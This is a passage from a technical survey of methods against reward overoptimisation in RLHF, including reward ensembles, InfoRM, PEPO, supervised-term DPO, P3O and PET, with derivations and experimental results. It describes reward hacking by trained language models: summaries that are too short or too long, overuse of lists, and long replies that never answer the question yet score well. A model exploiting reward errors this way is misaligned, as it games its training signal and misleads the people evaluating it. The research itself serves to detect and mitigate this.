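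The weights can also become very large. If each response has 100 tokens and every token becomes 10% more likely, the pair's weight is about 190 million, and this one pair would dominate the training step. Nguyen and colleagues therefore cap the weights. This makes training more stable, but the weighted loss then no longer matches the policy's own distribution exactly. They report that the method reduces overoptimisation, especially when $\beta$ is small.

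Dividing by the reference model's probability is correct only if that model generated the responses in the pairs, so a mismatched dataset distorts the weights just as it distorts a divergence penalty. Even with correct weights, the method can only change how much each comparison in the dataset counts. If the policy begins to favour a response that nobody compared, there is no weight to adjust for it.

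## Penalising disagreement and uncertainty in reward models

A divergence penalty depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, whether or not the reward model scores the new responses accurately. A more direct approach is to estimate the reward model's uncertainty about each response and subtract it from the score. A single reward model gives no margin of error, so researchers often train several, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the score is unreliable.

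### Combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two cautious ways to combine the scores $\hat r_1,\dots,\hat r_k$ of $k$ reward models. One takes the lowest score, and the other takes the mean $\bar r$ and subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance:

$$\hat r_{\min}(x,y)=\min_i \hat r_i(x,y),\qquad \hat r_{\mathrm{var}}(x,y)=\bar r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\big(\hat r_i(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2.$$

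Suppose five reward models score three responses, and $\lambda=0.5$.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| F | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 0.4 | 1.68 | 0.40 | 1.48 |
| G | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| H | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 7.0 | 1.80 | 0.50 | −1.58 |

Each rule selects a different response. The plain mean selects H because of one extreme score, so Coste and colleagues do not count it as conservative. Using the lowest score rules out F because one model scores it low, although the other four score it highly. The variance rule does not rule out F for that disagreement, but $\lambda$ has to suit the scale of the rewards, since doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the variance. The variance rule also penalises unusually high scores, which is why H's penalised score is lower than all five of its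 original scores.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They treat the reward of a response as a probability distribution $p$ instead of a single number. Under the usual KL penalty with weight $\beta$, the pessimistic reward is then

$$\tilde r(x,y)=-\beta\log\mathbb E_{p}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

This formula approaches the mean when $\beta$ is large and the lowest score when $\beta$ is close to zero. The first two terms of its expansion for large $\beta$ give the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance, so $\lambda=0.5$ corresponds to $\beta=1$. At $\beta=1$, the full formula gives F 1.42, G 1.00 and H 0.72, so H's score of −1.58 comes from dropping the later terms. At $\beta=0.1$, the values are 0.56, 1.00 and 0.52, and G ranks first.

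The scores also need a common zero point, because preference labels determine only differences in reward. If one model scored every response to a prompt 10 points higher than the other models did, the lowest score would always come from one of those others. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which pulls every model's scores towards zero.

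### Five models trained on the same labels

Coste and colleagues used the gold-reward design with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy, proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The preference data covered 46,000 prompts and came in two versions, one with clean labels and one with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement between human raters. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data. The members differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the examples.

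Neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation in best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 samples, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average result from a single reward model.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without notably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, the penalty needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered final performance. The cautious rules still helped when the reward model was about as large as the policy.

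These results date from 2023 and come from small models. The errors in the noisy labels were random, but human raters also make systematic errors, which are harder for an ensemble to detect.

### Different pretraining seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference labels to test whether the members of a reward model ensemble need to differ before fine-tuning. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times, producing 25 reward models for every task and size.

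On held-out data like their training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, their accuracy on the TL;DR summarisation task averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores diverged once responses were optimised for high reward. On both summarisation and dialogue, two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses out of 16 more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run also overrated the response that one of them scored highest, while models from other runs scored it much lower. Larger models did not close this gap. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement further, especially with a weak KL penalty.

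The team then built ensembles of five reward models that differed either in pretraining or only in fine-tuning. Both kinds of ensemble beat single reward models, and those with different pretraining did better. Using the ensemble's lowest score, which had worked well for Coste and colleagues, did worse than using the mean, the median or the mean minus one standard deviation.

Even the more diverse ensembles did not prevent all reward hacking. Summaries became too short when training rewarded factual accuracy and too long when it rewarded general quality, and assistants overused stock answer formats. In one example, every reward model in the ensemble gave a positive score to a long reply that did not answer the question. Dai and colleagues' support test could also miss such a reply if each of its tokens was a likely continuation.

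### Why unanimous error looks like certainty

Write the score from member $i$ as

$$\hat r_i(x,y)=r^*(x,y)+c(x,y)+e_i(x,y),$$

where $c$ is the error that all members share and $e_i$ is the part that differs between them. The shared error cancels from every difference between two members, so the variance depends only on the $e_i$. If every member overrates a response by the same amount, the variance is zero and the ensemble looks certain. Taking the lowest score does not help either. As Coste and colleagues note, it prevents overoptimisation only if at least one member does not overrate the response.

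Suppose the shared error is 2.0 and the individual errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. The lowest of five scores is still too high by about 1.65 on average. Expanding the ensemble to 25 members reduces this only to about 1.41. The variance rule with five members and $\lambda=0.5$ removes about 0.04 of the error. Optimisation makes this worse because the penalty discourages the policy from exploiting errors on which the members differ, so exploiting the shared errors becomes the easiest way to get a high score.

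Ensemble members share errors when they share labels, pretraining or architecture. Changing only the seed also doesn't reveal all the uncertainty that comes from having few labels. For example, if the reward is linear in fixed features and has a unique best fit, fully trained members with the same data are identical, so their disagreement is zero however small the dataset is. Training each member on a different random resample of the data restores some variation. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) does this and uses disagreement among three reward models as a diagnostic signal.

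*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) combines disagreement between human raters with disagreement in an ensemble, and gives less weight to rewards when either is high. In simulated decision and control tasks, the method reduced incidents of reward hacking by up to 93.6% compared with nine baselines. The tests did not include language models. Rater disagreement also cannot reveal a bias that all raters share.

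### Estimating uncertainty from one model's features

Training and running five reward models takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less, in which the reward models share one network and differ only in their output layers or in low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen model. An earlier comparison it cites found adapters more effective against reward hacking than separate output layers. Another design averages the weights of several reward models into one, which can make the score more robust but leaves no disagreement to measure.

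A single reward model can also provide an estimate of uncertainty through its features, the list of numbers from which its last layers compute the score. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual those features are:

$$D(x,y)=\sqrt{\big(h(x,y)-\mu\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(h(x,y)-\mu\big)}.$$

Here $h(x,y)$ is the feature vector of a response, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the features over a reference set of responses. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response 0.5 above the mean on only the first feature has a distance of 0.5, while one 0.5 above the mean on only the second has a distance of 5. The penalty in Zhu and colleagues' linear analysis has the same form, but its matrix is computed from the feature differences between the two responses in each recorded pair.

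The distance reflects only differences that the features represent. If a reward model's features are the same for a real citation and a fabricated one, both get the same distance and the same score.

### The information-theoretic reward model

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) try to learn features for which this distance is a better guide. One part of their reward model, InfoRM, turns each response into a mean and a variance for a short random vector, and a second part scores a sample from that distribution. Training combines the usual preference loss with a penalty that pulls the distribution towards a standard normal. Retaining information about the response raises this penalty, so the model should keep mainly what helps to predict the labels. This can remove incidental detail, but a bias in the labels can survive because it helps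 to predict them.

Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to identify hacked responses by signs such as excessive caution, repetition and irrelevance. Across four language models and 15 datasets, these responses lay much farther than normal ones from the starting model's responses in InfoRM's feature space. Outliers in a standard reward model's features were not a reliable sign of hacking. The team therefore uses the distance penalty, $\hat r(x,y)-\gamma D(x,y)$, only with InfoRM.

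GPT-4 also judged the trained policies. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, InfoRM without the penalty beat an ensemble that used the lowest score by about 15 to 40 percentage points (wins minus losses). InfoRM with the penalty beat plain InfoRM by 3 to 12 points on those prompts and by 15 to 26 points on harmlessness prompts, where plain InfoRM still showed some hacking. The penalty therefore mattered more on harmlessness than on helpfulness, where most of the advantage over ensembles came from the new reward model. The experiments had no gold reward, so both the hacking labels and the win rates depend on GPT-4.

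Miao and colleagues argue that their penalty is equivalent to pessimism. They start from a reward that is linear in fixed features, $\theta^\top h(x,y)$, and an ellipsoid of weights $\theta$ that are plausible given the labels. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the lowest reward under any weights in the ellipsoid is the fitted reward minus a multiple of a distance. The shape of the ellipsoid depends on the covariance of feature differences between paired responses. If the two responses in each pair are independent samples from the starting model and the features average zero, this covariance is about twice that of a single response's features, so the distance is the one in the penalty, up to a constant factor.

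The derivation applies only loosely to the method. InfoRM scores its features with a nonlinear network, and the experiments started from models trained on ShareGPT conversations but used preference data from Anthropic, with responses written by Anthropic's own models. One step also treats the worst case for the whole policy as equal to the average of the worst cases for each response, although that average is generally lower. Finally, the derivation sums the covariance over the dataset, so the margin shrinks as labels accumulate, whereas the penalty uses an average, so with a fixed $\gamma$ it stays the same size regardless of their number.

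### Splitting the preference data

The divergence penalties in the previous section can fail when the reference model did not write the responses in the dataset. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO), which avoids this problem with an ensemble of policies instead of reward models. PEPO divides the preference pairs into $L$ separate subsets and trains a DPO-style policy on each, using a different LoRA adapter for each policy on the same frozen model.

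The training loss adds a positive shift to the DPO margin, so each policy learns a smaller reward gap from the same win rate. In the theory, the shift depends on how many comparisons of a pair the subset contains. It is 0.69 for a response that won 8 of 10 comparisons and about 0.10 for one that won 80 of 100. In the language model experiments, the shift was a tuned hyperparameter and made little difference.

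PEPO combines the policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_L$ by taking the lowest probability that any of them gives a response:

$$\hat\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\min_{\ell}\;\pi_\ell(y\mid x)\,e^{-\zeta_\ell(x)}.$$

The correction $\zeta_\ell(x)$ puts the implied rewards on a common scale for each prompt, for the same reason that reward ensembles need a common zero point. The resulting policy is the best KL-penalised policy when each response's reward is the lowest that any member implies.

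Suppose three policies assign probabilities of 0.40, 0.02 and 0.01 to one response, perhaps because the first policy's training subset happened to contain a label favouring it. They assign 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40 to a second response, and 0.10, 0.53 and 0.59 to a third. If we ignore the corrections, the minimum probabilities are 0.01, 0.40 and 0.10, which rescale to 2%, 78% and 20%. The first response almost disappears, even though one policy gave it a probability of 0.40.

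Rescaling over all possible responses is impossible for a language model, but rejection sampling avoids it. It draws a response from one member and accepts it with probability equal to the minimum divided by that member's probability. In the example, it accepts 51% of draws. If the minimum were 10% lower than the member's probability at every token, it would accept a 100-token response about once in 38,000 draws. Barla and colleagues therefore apply the minimum one token at a time in their main experiments, which is faster but only approximates the policy in the formula.

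### PEPO's guarantee

For a finite number of prompts $|\mathcal X|$ and responses $|\mathcal A|$, with $n$ preference pairs, rewards between 0 and $R$, and logarithmic factors left out, Barla and colleagues prove that

$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi^*}\,e^{R}\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|^2}{n}},$$

where $J_\beta$ is the true reward minus the KL penalty. The coefficient $C_{\pi^*}$ is the one in χPO's bound, measured against the data distribution, so single-policy coverage is again enough. PEPO needs to know neither that distribution nor the coefficient.

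The proof requires the number of members, $L$, to be at least $\tfrac72\log(|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|^2/\delta)$, so that the combined reward is a valid lower bound with probability $1-\delta$. A larger $L$ leaves each member with less data, so the smallest $L$ that meets this condition is best. For one prompt with 20 possible responses and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives 32 members, but in the team's own test on a problem of that size, three worked best. For 100-token responses from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the formula would require more than 7,000 members, and $|\mathcal A|^2$ would make the bound useless.

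The theorem treats each response as a separate item, whereas a language model generalises from one response to another. χPO's guarantee allows for generalisation but assumes that the reference model generated the data. Barla and colleagues leave open whether a DPO-like method can allow for generalisation without that assumption.

### PEPO's experiments

A small experiment with three possible responses isolates the effect of a mismatched reference model. The dataset consists mostly of the best response. When the reference model matches the data distribution, PEPO and χPO both beat DPO. When the reference model instead assigns 99.95% probability to a poor response, χPO fails because it treats the best response as uncertain, while PEPO still finds it.

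The language model experiments used UltraFeedback, a dataset with responses from many models, including GPT-4. Plain DPO improved for the first few passes through the data and then got worse. Stopping at the lowest validation loss did not give the best win rate. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off. It used three ensemble members for Llama and two for the 7-billion-parameter models, where adding more reduced performance. The table gives each method's win rate against the initial model on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, after the number of passes that worked best for that method.

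| Method | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| PEPO, applied token by token | 76.1 | 87.2 |
| χPO | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| DPO with an added imitation term | 69.7 | 72.4 |

The method beats χPO by 5.4 and 4.4 points, with standard errors of 1.2 to 1.6 points. These results support the method as a practical heuristic more than they support the theorem, which does not cover token-by-token sampling. In a separate comparison on Llama, rejection sampling gave a better win rate but took longer, and that version also relaxed the minimum well beyond what the proof allows.

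Splitting the labels makes chance errors differ between members, because a label that is wrong by chance affects only one of them. But a bias throughout the dataset appears in every subset, and all the adapters share one pretrained model, so PEPO's members can still all make the same error. PEPO also produces a sampling procedure instead of a single set of weights, and generating each token requires running every adapter. Barla and colleagues therefore recommend it only as the last step of training.

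## Optimising against the least favourable reward that fits the data

Suppose a dataset compares responses A and B many times but never includes response C. Two reward functions fit the labels equally well. Both give A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, but one gives C a reward of 3 and the other gives it −2. If ordinary training picks the function that gives C a 3, the policy learns to write C. A policy trained against the least favourable reward writes A, because in the worst case C is worth −2 and A is still worth 1.

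An ensemble would protect against this only if at least one of its members happened to score C low. The max-min approach instead searches all the rewards the model can represent for one that does so. Zhan and colleagues' version keeps every reward whose fit to the labels is within a fixed tolerance, but finding the worst of these for each new policy takes too much computation for a language model. Several later methods reduce the computation needed for the search.

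### The max-min objective

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, replace the fixed tolerance with a charge for fitting the labels badly:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi_b}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]-\eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathcal L(r)\Big\}.$$

Here $\mathcal L(r)$ is the usual preference loss, averaged over the dataset, and $\pi_b$ is the baseline policy. The objective needs a baseline because labels determine only differences in reward. The weight $\eta$ controls how much less well the minimising reward can fit the preference data in order to lower the policy's advantage over the baseline.

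The amount of pessimism then depends on the data, without any explicit margin. Suppose one response won 80% of its comparisons with another, so the best-fitting reward gap is 1.39. The policy always writes the winner, the baseline always writes the loser, and $\eta=0.1$. If this pair makes up the whole dataset, the least favourable gap is 0.85. If it makes up only a fifth of the dataset, misfit on this pair counts for a fifth as much, and the least favourable gap falls to −0.85. Lowering the reward of a response that nobody compared does not worsen the fit, so the minimisation gives it the lowest value that the model allows.

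The minimisation uses a single reward function for all prompts and responses. Taking an ensemble's lowest score can use a different member for each response, so it is more pessimistic when both methods use the same set of rewards. Rashidinejad and Tian later replaced the KL term with a weighted entropy to handle sparse labels.

### How the objective becomes DPO plus a supervised loss

Solving the problem directly would mean training a policy and a reward model against each other, which is often unstable. Liu and colleagues reduce the problem to a single loss.

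The first step is to swap the maximum and the minimum, so that the reward is chosen first and the policy is then optimised for it. The swap is valid if the set of possible rewards is compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and the objective is convex in the reward, or close enough to it. A linear reward model with bounded weights meets both conditions. A neural network of fixed size generally does not, because it may be unable to represent the average of two rewards that it can represent separately.

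The KL term is essential here because it leaves only one best reply to the least favourable reward. Suppose the labels allow two uncompared responses to have rewards of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or any mixture of the two. The least favourable mixture gives both a reward of 0.5. Without the KL term, always writing the first response is a best reply to that reward, even though its worst-case reward is 0. With the KL term, if the reference model writes the two responses equally often, the only best reply is to do the same, which has a worst-case reward of 0.5.

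For a fixed reward, the best policy is the $\pi_r$ from the derivation of DPO, and its expected reward minus the KL penalty is $\beta\log Z_r(x)$. The problem becomes

$$\min_r\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb E_{y'\sim\pi_b}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y')\big]+\mathcal L(r)\Big\},\qquad Z_r(x)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

The objective no longer contains the policy, and the pessimism now comes from $\log Z_r(x)$. This term is large when the reward function gives a high score to anything the reference model might write, so minimising it lowers every high score that the labels do not support.

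The last step expresses the reward through its own best policy, as in DPO: $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z_r$. In the bracket, $\beta\log Z_r(x)$ cancels and leaves $-\beta\log\pi_r(y'\mid x)$ plus a part that training cannot change. The preference loss $\mathcal L(r)$ turns into the DPO loss. What remains is

$$\min_\pi\;\Big\{\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)-\eta\beta\,\mathbb E_{y'\sim\pi_b}\big[\log\pi(y'\mid x)\big]\Big\}.$$

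If the baseline is the distribution of preferred responses, the added term is the standard supervised fine-tuning loss on those responses. Liu and colleagues call the method Regularized Preference Optimization. Other researchers had already added similar losses to preference training, and the derivation gives a reason why this should reduce overoptimisation.

### What the supervised term changes

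A small example from the same paper has three responses $a$, $b$ and $c$, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the dataset has one comparison, in which $a$ beat $b$. The DPO loss is lowest when $b$ has a probability of zero, no matter how the rest is divided between $a$ and $c$, so a policy that writes $a$ half of the time and $c$ the other half is optimal under this loss. The supervised term falls as the probability of $a$ rises, so the combined loss is lowest only when the policy always writes $a$.

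If $b$ had won the comparison in this example by chance, the combined loss would still lead the policy to write $b$ every time. The supervised term protects against responses that nobody compared, but it adds weight to whichever response the label favoured. It also trains the policy to imitate the preferred response just as strongly when both responses are poor.

Changing $\beta$ in DPO cannot have the same effect, because $\beta$ scales the update for each pair, while the supervised term changes its direction. DPO raises the log-probability of a preferred response with a weight of $\beta$ times the probability that the policy's implied reward assigns to the opposite label. The supervised term raises it with a constant weight of $\eta\beta$. With $\eta=0.005$, the value used in the experiments, the supervised weight is 1% of DPO's at the start of training, when the implied probability is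 one half. The two weights become equal once the implied reward assigns the label a probability of 99.5%. The supervised term therefore matters mainly for pairs that the policy already fits almost perfectly.

### The guarantee and the experiments

With $n$ preference pairs, the max-min policy's shortfall against any comparator shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ if the comparator's coverage coefficient, as Zhan and colleagues define it, is finite. The guarantee carries over to the combined loss when the conditions for the swap hold. It also assumes that the true reward is among the candidates and that both $\eta$ and $\beta$ shrink as the dataset grows. In practice, developers choose fixed values for both by trial and error.

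Liu and colleagues extend the result to new prompts, which the support rule in BSPO does not address. The bound is multiplied by the largest ratio between a prompt's probability in use and its probability in training. To argue that this ratio was moderate in their tests, they plotted the embeddings of training and test prompts along the two main directions of variation and found that the two sets overlapped. The embeddings have 1,536 dimensions, so overlap along two directions is weak evidence that the ratio is moderate.

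The experiments followed the training recipes of two public chat models of about 7 billion parameters, Zephyr-beta and Zephyr-gemma, and added the supervised term to DPO. The table shows scores on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to multi-turn questions on a scale of 1 to 10, and length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.

| Recipe and method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
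| Zephyr-beta, DPO | 7.28 | 21.2% |
| Zephyr-beta, DPO plus supervised loss | 7.38 | 23.3% |
| Zephyr-gemma, DPO | 7.69 | 15.4% |
| Zephyr-gemma, DPO plus supervised loss | 7.92 | 15.5% |

The combined loss scored higher every time, but never by much. On held-out prompts, it beat DPO 56% of the time with the first recipe and 54% with the second. Each figure comes from 150 prompts, so the standard error is about 4 percentage points and neither result would be convincing alone. The clearest change was in the probability of the preferred responses, which fell steadily under DPO and stayed notably higher with the supervised term. However, the supervised term directly rewards a higher probability, and this does not by itself mean better answers.

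Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, develop a closely related method by changing the reward fit. They add a term to the preference loss for the reward that the best policy could earn under the fitted function, which corresponds to $\beta\log Z_r(x)$ above. For a fixed dataset, the term's sign favours reward functions under which even the best policy earns little. When developers can collect new labels, the opposite sign favours those under which it earns a lot, which leads the policy to try responses whose value is still uncertain. Like DPO, the method trains the policy directly, without a separate reward model.

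### Pessimistic distillation of a reward model

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, argue for bringing back the explicit reward model. Most pairs in a preference dataset have a single label, and DPO's loss on such a pair keeps falling as the implied reward gap grows towards infinity. If every response appears in only one pair and the policy can set each probability freely, a policy minimises the loss by giving every rejected response zero probability and every preferred response any positive probability. The preferred responses could have a total probability of 0.0001, with the rest going to text outside the dataset. Raising $\beta$ slows the approach to such a policy but doesn't change which policies minimise the loss.

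Distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another, gives the gap a finite target. Developers first fit a reward model $\hat r$ and then train the policy to match its differences:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{distil}}=\mathbb E\left[\left(\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}+\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

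If the reward model scores $y_1$ 1.5 higher than $y_2$, the loss is lowest when the policy's implied reward has the same gap, and a larger gap raises the loss. The pairs don't need preference labels, so training can include text that no rater has seen. The reward model can score all the pairs once, before training begins. Fisch and colleagues prove that, with sufficiently diverse pairs, the method has the same solution as reinforcement learning on $\hat r$ with a KL penalty, so it also inherits the errors in $\hat r$.

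The pessimistic version addresses those errors by replacing $\hat r$ with a family of plausible reward models and looking for the policy whose improvement is largest under the least favourable one. Fisch and colleagues show that this amounts to adding one more KL term to the distillation loss. If the baseline in Liu and colleagues' objective is the reference model, the supervised term is also a KL term, equal to $\eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ plus a constant. This divergence runs in the opposite direction from the usual penalty and is large when the policy gives very low probability to responses that are likely under the reference model. For example, cutting a response's probability from 0.5 to 0.001 contributes about 3.1 nats.

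In the experiments, distillation performed about as well as earlier direct methods when the preference data were unbiased, and significantly better when they were biased, especially in its pessimistic form. This result is compatible with the earlier argument that pessimism cannot remove a bias shared by every plausible reward, because Fisch and colleagues assume that at least one reward model in the family is a reasonable guide to what people prefer.

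### Preferences that form cycles

The methods above assume that some reward function explains the labels, but no reward function can explain preferences that form a cycle. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch et al., 2025) therefore uses a preference function $p(y,y')$, the probability that response $y$ beats response $y'$, and does not assume that this probability comes from a reward function.

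The natural goal is then a policy that no alternative beats more than half of the time. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this policy as the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to produce the preferred response. If three responses form a cycle and each beats the next 80% of the time, the equilibrium policy produces all three equally often and wins half of its comparisons with any mixture of them.

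Adding pessimism in the obvious way can lead a policy to produce responses that nobody has compared. Suppose $y_1$ always beats $y_2$, and nobody has compared $y_3$ with either. The pessimistic policy maximises its win rate against the worst combination of opponent and plausible preference function. If it always produces $y_1$ or always produces $y_3$, the opponent can produce the other, and the data don't rule out that the other always wins. The policy therefore does best by producing each half of the time, which guarantees a win rate of 25%, but half of its responses are then ones that nobody has compared. If $y_1$ would in fact always beat $y_3$, a policy that always produces $y_1$ beats the pessimistic policy 75% of the time.

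Pessimism about rewards makes an unseen response unattractive, but pessimism about preferences also makes that response hard to beat when an opponent produces it, so the policy limits its losses by producing it too. Gupta and colleagues solve this by limiting the opponent to policies that the dataset covers. In the example, the opponent can then produce only $y_1$ or $y_2$, and a policy that always produces $y_1$ wins at least half of the time.

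For any covered policy $\pi$, they prove that the resulting policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$p^*(\hat\pi,\pi)\;\ge\;\tfrac12-2\sqrt{C\varepsilon},$$

where $p^*$ is the true preference function, $C$ limits how far covered policies may move from the data, and $\varepsilon$ is the most that two plausible preference functions can disagree, on average, over pairs from the data distribution. With $C=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the policy wins at least 37% of comparisons with any covered policy. This does not contradict Huang and colleagues' negative result for cyclic preferences, because the guarantee makes no promise about uncovered policies.

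### From the game to P3O

The practical algorithm, Pessimistic Preference-based Policy Optimization (P3O), trains a policy and a preference model together:

$$\max_\pi\min_p\;p(\pi,\bar\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\mu}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat p(y,y')\,\|\,p(y,y')\big)\big].$$

Here $\hat p$ is the preference model that fits the labels best, and $\mu$ is the data distribution. The last term keeps $p$ close to $\hat p$ on responses like those in the dataset but does not constrain it elsewhere. (Gupta and colleagues print a minus sign before this term, presumably by mistake, since a minus sign would reward departures from the fitted model.) At each step, the policy moves towards responses that $p$ scores highly, and $p$ moves towards scoring the policy's responses lower.

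The opponent $\bar\pi$ is a moving average of the policy's own past versions, optionally mixed with the data distribution. It replaces the most damaging covered opponent, which would take too much computation to find. This substitution gives only an upper bound on the exact objective, which can be low even when the bound is high, so the guarantee does not carry over to P3O. A variant called PRPO uses a Bradley-Terry reward model instead of the general preference model.

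Gupta and colleagues tested the exact objective on a problem with three responses, one of them rare in the data. Restricting the opponent helped most when the rare response was poor and hardly appeared in the data. When the rare response was good, methods without pessimism could do well with even a few comparisons.

The language model experiments covered two tasks. For TL;DR summaries, the policy had 770 million parameters and the preference and reward models had 3 billion. For Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, all were PaLM models with 8 billion parameters. Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the responses. The baselines were DPO, REINFORCE (a simple reinforcement learning algorithm) and Nash-EMA, which trains on a preference model without pessimism.

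On both tasks, P3O and PRPO soon reached higher win rates over the starting model than DPO and REINFORCE did, and kept them as training continued. DPO's win rate fell substantially with further training. DPO and REINFORCE also needed strong KL penalties to reach their best results. Of the two pessimistic methods, P3O did better, which suggests that a general preference model captured something that a reward model missed.

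The exception was Nash-EMA, which matched the pessimistic methods' win rates over the starting model on helpfulness. But its responses were some 40% to 50% longer, and it formatted more than half of them as lists. REINFORCE produced lists almost every time. When the judge was told to look for answers that were concise as well as helpful, P3O and PRPO did much better against Nash-EMA. A single judge with ordinary instructions can therefore reward the habits that reward hacking produces.

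On summaries, REINFORCE wrote far longer texts than those in the dataset, while P3O and PRPO wrote texts of about the same average length as the preferred summaries. Yet REINFORCE stayed closer to the reference model in KL divergence than either of them. A KL penalty would therefore have penalised P3O and PRPO more, even though their summaries were better. The researchers did not mix the data distribution into the opponent, because it was similar to the reference model in these experiments. The tests on language models are therefore stronger evidence for training against a pessimistic preference model than for limiting the opponent to covered policies.

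### Fine-tuning the reward against best-of-N sampling

P3O keeps changing its preference model for as long as the policy trains. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, separate the two stages. Their method, PET, makes the reward model pessimistic first, and any ordinary algorithm can then optimise a policy on the result. In the notation used above, PET solves

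$$\min_r\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi_N}\Big\{\eta\,\big(\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_b}[r]\big)+\mathcal L(r)\Big\},$$

where $\Pi_N$ contains only policies that draw $N$ responses from a fixed model and return one according to some reward function.

This restriction makes the inner maximum easy. Among these policies, the one that earns the most under a reward function $r$ is best-of-N sampling with $r$ itself, since it returns the highest-scoring response in every batch. No policy training is needed. Each step of PET has four parts:

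1. Draw 64 responses to a prompt and find the one with the highest current score.
2. Draw one response from the baseline policy.
3. Update the reward model to lower the top response's score relative to the baseline response.
4. In the same update, keep the reward model accurate on a batch of preference labels.

If the top response resembles summaries that raters preferred, lowering its score makes the reward model less accurate on the labels, and the preference loss pushes the score back up. If it scored well because of a quirk that the labelled comparisons don't cover, the preference loss doesn't counteract the reduction. In the experiments, the fine-tuned reward model was more pessimistic than the original but fitted the labels equally well.

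PET has no KL term. Xu and colleagues argue that the minimisation already makes the method pessimistic and that a KL penalty only makes it overcautious. They also prove a bound like Liu and colleagues' without the term that the KL penalty contributes. But they assume the final reward is the least favourable one for the final policy, which can fail when responses tie for the highest score. For example, suppose a well-covered response with a reward of 0.4 joins the two uncompared responses from before, whose rewards add up to 1. The minimisation gives each uncompared response 0.5, so best-of-N returns one of those two. If the sampling model nearly always draws the one whose true reward is 0, the result is much worse than the covered response. The KL term prevents this in Liu and colleagues' derivation.

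### PET on summaries and film reviews

The main experiments used TL;DR, with Pythia-1B for every policy and reward model. Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct judged each summary against one written by a person. The table gives the win rate of best-of-N sampling with each reward model, in percent.

| Samples | Ordinary reward | Pessimistic reward |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 | 28.4 | 38.2 |
| 32 | 32.0 | 36.6 |
| 64 | 32.0 | 39.2 |
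| 128 | 34.2 | 36.8 |

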